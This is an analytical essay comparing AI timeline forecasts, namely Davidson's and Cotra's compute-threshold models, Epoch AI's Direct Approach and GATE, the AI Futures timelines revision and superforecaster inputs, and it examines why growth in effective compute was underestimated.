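Crox ran Davidson's model with its original settings and got full automation in 2040. Faster growth alone (about 12-fold a year) moved the date to late 2034, the lower threshold alone moved it to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028.

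The share of the shift due to growth depends on which change is applied first. Faster growth brings the forecast forward by about five years at the old threshold but only about three at the new one. The lower threshold brings it forward by eight years at the old growth rate and six at the new one. Averaged over the two orders, growth accounts for about four of the eleven years and the threshold for seven. Crox attributes about half the change to growth, which is right only if growth is applied first.

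If effective compute grew 12-fold every year, it would rise from the 3e24 FLOP of 2022's largest run to 1e36 by about the end of 2032, some two years before the model's date. Part of the difference probably comes from a cap in Davidson's model, which limits training to 10% of the available computing power. With his original settings, training runs hit the cap around 2029, and physical compute then grows only about 25% a year.

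Crox also had to enter algorithmic progress indirectly. In the version that Open Philanthropy published, Davidson calculates software progress from the money, people and AI labour that go into research. Each doubling of these inputs gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so Crox set the inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year to make efficiency grow about 3-fold (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). This matches the measured rate of progress, but nobody has shown that research effort grew that fast.

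In Crox's central scenario, AI can do more than 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, more than 20% by the end of 2026, half by the end of 2027 and nearly all by the end of 2028. Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 fits this path. Crox's aggressive case, with full automation by the end of 2026, looks wrong. The match in 2026 mainly supports his growth rates, because thresholds that differ by a factor of thousands can predict almost the same early automation.

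### Why the growth forecasts were too low

Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, attributes the missed dates mostly to algorithms improving faster than forecasters expected. He divides the actual 10.7-fold yearly growth in effective compute into 3.6-fold for physical compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms. By his account, Cotra and Davidson expected about 3.6-fold growth in total. He says they were close on spending and chip prices, but left out longer training runs and expected algorithms to improve only 1.3-fold a year.

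Alexander's 3.6-fold figure is hard to reconcile with the 2.5-fold that Crox gives for Davidson's model. Cotra's long-run assumptions about chip prices, spending and algorithms also multiply to about 2.5-fold. The dates provide another check, since GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP to train in 2020 and Cotra's median requirement is 1e35.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Year the largest run reaches 1e35 FLOP |
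|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold | 2031 |

Cotra's published median was 2052, so 2.5-fold better summarizes what she expected over the whole period. The higher figure may describe only the early years, because according to Epoch AI's guide she expected training runs to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly afterwards. Alexander also gives 3.6-fold as the actual growth of physical compute, so he may have mixed up two numbers.

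The choice of growth figures affects his diagnosis. If forecasters expected 3.6-fold growth, algorithms explain about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. If they expected 2.5-fold growth and got 12-fold, algorithms explain just over half, and faster growth in physical compute explains the rest.

### One study of image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown at OpenAI. They trained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the 2012 program that began the deep-learning boom. The most efficient one, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, a halving roughly every 16 months.

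Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving their score on a narrow test, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement. She warned that readers might reasonably speed the rate up instead.

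A halving every 16 months is a 1.7-fold improvement a year, so her adjustment accounts for about a third of the gap between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and the study itself for the rest. Alexander argues that measured progress is slow on easy tasks, such as matching AlexNet, because researchers have already found the simple improvements. Computer vision as a whole progressed faster, at 0.4 OOM (2.5-fold) a year, according to a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu that Epoch AI cites in the notes to its Direct Approach model.

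Critics had noticed that the algorithmic forecast was the weak point in Cotra's estimate. The blogger nostalgebraist mentioned it only briefly and mainly objected to her reliance on falling chip prices. Marius Hobbhahn correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone isn't enough, because Cotra also limited how far algorithms could improve. For the medium-horizon anchor, the limit was three orders of magnitude, from 3e34 FLOP down to 3e31. At threefold annual progress, developers would have reached it by about 2026. A run of 3e31 physical FLOP is about 60,000 times the size of Grok 4's, and reaching that size would take eight more years at fourfold annual growth. Alexander's account therefore requires a higher limit as well as a faster rate, and there is much less evidence about the limit.

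### The Direct Approach, step by step

For Epoch AI's 2023 method, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) asked in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a person's. The method does not rely on comparisons with the brain. Barnett and Besiroglu argued that a model that can write long scientific papers indistinguishable from real ones must be able to do the science.

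The calculation starts from the scaling law that DeepMind fitted for Chinchilla, which predicts how well a model guesses the next token of human text:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model guesses. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants. E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, because human writing is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, and together they measure how much the model's writing still differs from a person's.

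The next step turns this excess loss into a length of text. Imagine an ideal judge who starts at even odds and updates after each token. Each token provides, on average, an amount of evidence equal to the excess loss. Reaching 90% confidence takes about 1.76 units of evidence, so:

tokens the judge needs ≈ 1.76 ÷ excess loss

A human judge needs more text than an ideal one to tell a model's writing from a person's, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the length an ideal judge would need by a slowdown factor. In an internal poll, Epoch AI's staff gave a median guess of 53 for this factor. The last input is the length of text over which the model must pass for human. Its default 80% interval is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, chosen with scientific papers in mind, which average about 5,600 tokens.

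The middle of that interval on a logarithmic scale is about 21,000 tokens. If a human judge needs 21,000, an ideal judge needs about 400, which corresponds to an excess loss of 0.0044. With Epoch AI's values for the constants, the cheapest way to get there is a model with 1.8e15 parameters trained on 4.7e18 tokens. At six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 1.8e15 × 4.7e18 ≈ 5e34 FLOP

This estimate is close to Cotra's 1e35, although the methods have almost nothing in common. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because small changes in the inputs change the result enormously. Under this scaling law, making the required text ten times longer adds 6.5 OOMs, and the 80% interval for text length alone covers 13 OOMs of compute. The calculation also requires about 300,000 times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B, and it extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the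 runs DeepMind measured.

Barnett and Besiroglu called the result an upper limit because a model can be good at something without doing it the way people do, as when a program plays excellent Go in a style no human would use. Reasoning models have made this limit looser. Reinforcement learning has improved their mathematics and programming without making them better at predicting human text, so the loss now tracks ability less closely.

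One advantage of Barnett and Besiroglu's method over biological anchors is that experiments could reduce the uncertainty in its inputs. They suggested showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it, and comparing their performance with the ideal judge's. This would replace the staff poll on the slowdown factor with a measurement.

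Epoch AI changed the model several times in 2023. In July it adjusted for the method giving an upper limit by multiplying each requirement's distance from 1e25 FLOP, on a logarithmic scale, by five sevenths. This lowers a requirement of 5e34 FLOP to about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. In October it raised its estimate of annual spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246%, because it now used the trend for all notable models instead of only the largest. It also slightly raised its estimate of algorithmic progress.

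The resulting median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI said this output did not represent its overall view. At the new growth rates of roughly 1.1 orders of magnitude a year, cutting the compute requirement by nearly three orders of magnitude brings the date forward by only two or three years.

Epoch AI also lowered the probability of requirements near 1e25 FLOP, because developers had trained models of that size without producing transformative AI. It modeled the arrival of transformative AI as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs get larger, and counted how long developers had worked at each size without success. This lowers the probabilities gradually, which is better than cutting the distribution off at one point because a year without success at 1e25 FLOP is only modest evidence against a requirement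 of 1e26.

### GATE and the wrong base year

*GATE*'s default threshold for automating all tasks is about 3e36 FLOP (1e36.5), with a range from 1e33 to 1e41. It describes this default as a rough central estimate from Cotra's anchors. But Cotra's figures assume 2020 algorithms, while GATE's threshold assumes 2025 algorithms, because GATE sets software efficiency to 1 at the start of 2025. If the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, Cotra's 1e35 FLOP would be about 4e32 by 2025, almost four orders of magnitude below GATE's default.

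GATE gives an early date, 2034 with its median settings, according to AI Futures. The model finds the path of investment that would be best for society as a whole. On this path, investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when Epoch AI published the model, according to its announcement. The date therefore shows how soon the world could reach the threshold if it invested heavily enough, and isn't a forecast of what companies will do.

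GATE also limits algorithmic progress. The default limit is a further 10,000-fold gain in its table of inputs, though the accompanying text gives 100,000-fold, and the range is 50-fold to 100 million-fold. With the 10,000-fold limit, the final run needs at least 3e32 physical FLOP, about 600,000 times as much as Grok 4. The researchers call this limit highly speculative.

### AI Futures: why the dates moved later

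In April 2025 AI Futures published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The timeline model behind it estimated that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2027 to 2028. This is an AI that could do the work of 30 copies of each of a company's programmers, if every copy were as good as the company's best programmer and worked 30 times faster. The December 2025 update, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, estimates December 2031 with the settings of Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters. That is about five years later than the estimate from the older version that most resembles the new model.

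| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly for the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |

The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely. But improvements get harder to find, so the gain fades. The model also overestimated how much AI that was only halfway to a superhuman coder would speed up research, partly because of a programming error. About four of the five years therefore come from slower growth in effective compute. Corrections to the model mattered more than new evidence about AI.

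AI Futures also changed its headline target to the Automated Coder, which only has to match the human staff it replaces. Lifland's settings put that milestone in late 2030, about a year before the superhuman coder, so comparing headline dates understates the revision. He then added time for possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data, which moved his personal median to mid-2032. Kokotajlo's personal median was 2030.

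Kokotajlo also said he would move his dates earlier if the growth of time horizons didn't slow as he expected, or if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026. The last reliable measurements of time horizons showed no slowdown, which by his own test is evidence for earlier dates. It is weaker evidence about the compute requirement, because faster growth in effective compute would also keep the growth of time horizons from slowing.

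### Superforecasters and Cotra's model

FRI's tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). Several questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, as Hadshar explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 3.8e18 FLOP in 2025 | 7e17 FLOP in 2024 |
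| Compute prices halve every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on that run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed for fixed performance halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Together, the superforecasters' rates imply that effective compute would only about double each year. Using these rates in Cotra's model, with her compute requirement unchanged, moves the median date for transformative AI to about 2090 and lowers its probability by 2050 from about 46% to 20%. The slow growth in spending has the largest effect. Superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithms, but they were asked about image classifiers, while her estimate was for transformative AI.

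The superforecasters' spending forecast was already too low by 2023, when Epoch AI estimated the cost of the year's largest training run at $61 million. Grok 4 cost about $490 million in 2025, about half of Cotra's figure. That was 14 times what the superforecasters had forecast for 2024.

The tournament had no question about the compute requirement. Superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model with their own inputs gives about 35%. They must therefore have expected a much higher requirement or doubted that enough compute would produce such growth, but their answers don't show which. They also gave a slightly lower chance of such growth by 2100 than by 2070, which is impossible, so their exact numbers deserve little weight.

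### From compute thresholds to horizons, coding speed and revenue

Biological anchors are hard to test before transformative AI exists. Barnett and Besiroglu argued in 2023 that such forecasts predict only the end point, so nobody can check them against earlier milestones. AI Futures switched to the trend in METR's time horizons, which it considered better evidence and which forecasters can check against each new AI model.

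AI Futures thinks forecasts made with the older method have held up surprisingly well. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he revised the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted it for the late 2020s.

Kokotajlo prefers to measure how much AI speeds up coding. This would require a careful study every six months, from which forecasters could estimate when every engineer would be ten times as productive. Coding speed-up is closer to what matters for AI research than success on isolated tasks, but good data are lacking, partly because programmers overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR found.

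Revenue is easier to measure. In December 2025 AI Futures put the leading companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion a year, close to the world's output, around the end of 2031. But other fast-growing technology industries eventually slowed, and nobody knows what level of revenue would mean that AI can do all cognitive work.

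Each of these methods still needs a guess about the end point, such as a one-month horizon, a tenfold speed-up or most of the world economy. Only the horizon method gives a compute requirement, because AI Futures relates task length to effective compute. Extrapolating revenue or coding speed over time gives a date that assumes compute keeps growing as it has, and doesn't show how far AI would get if that growth stopped.

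Forecasting sites such as Metaculus have the same limitation. If the median date on Metaculus moves three years later, forecasters may expect a higher requirement, slower growth in spending or new regulation, or they may now read the question differently. Wording alone can have a large effect. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.
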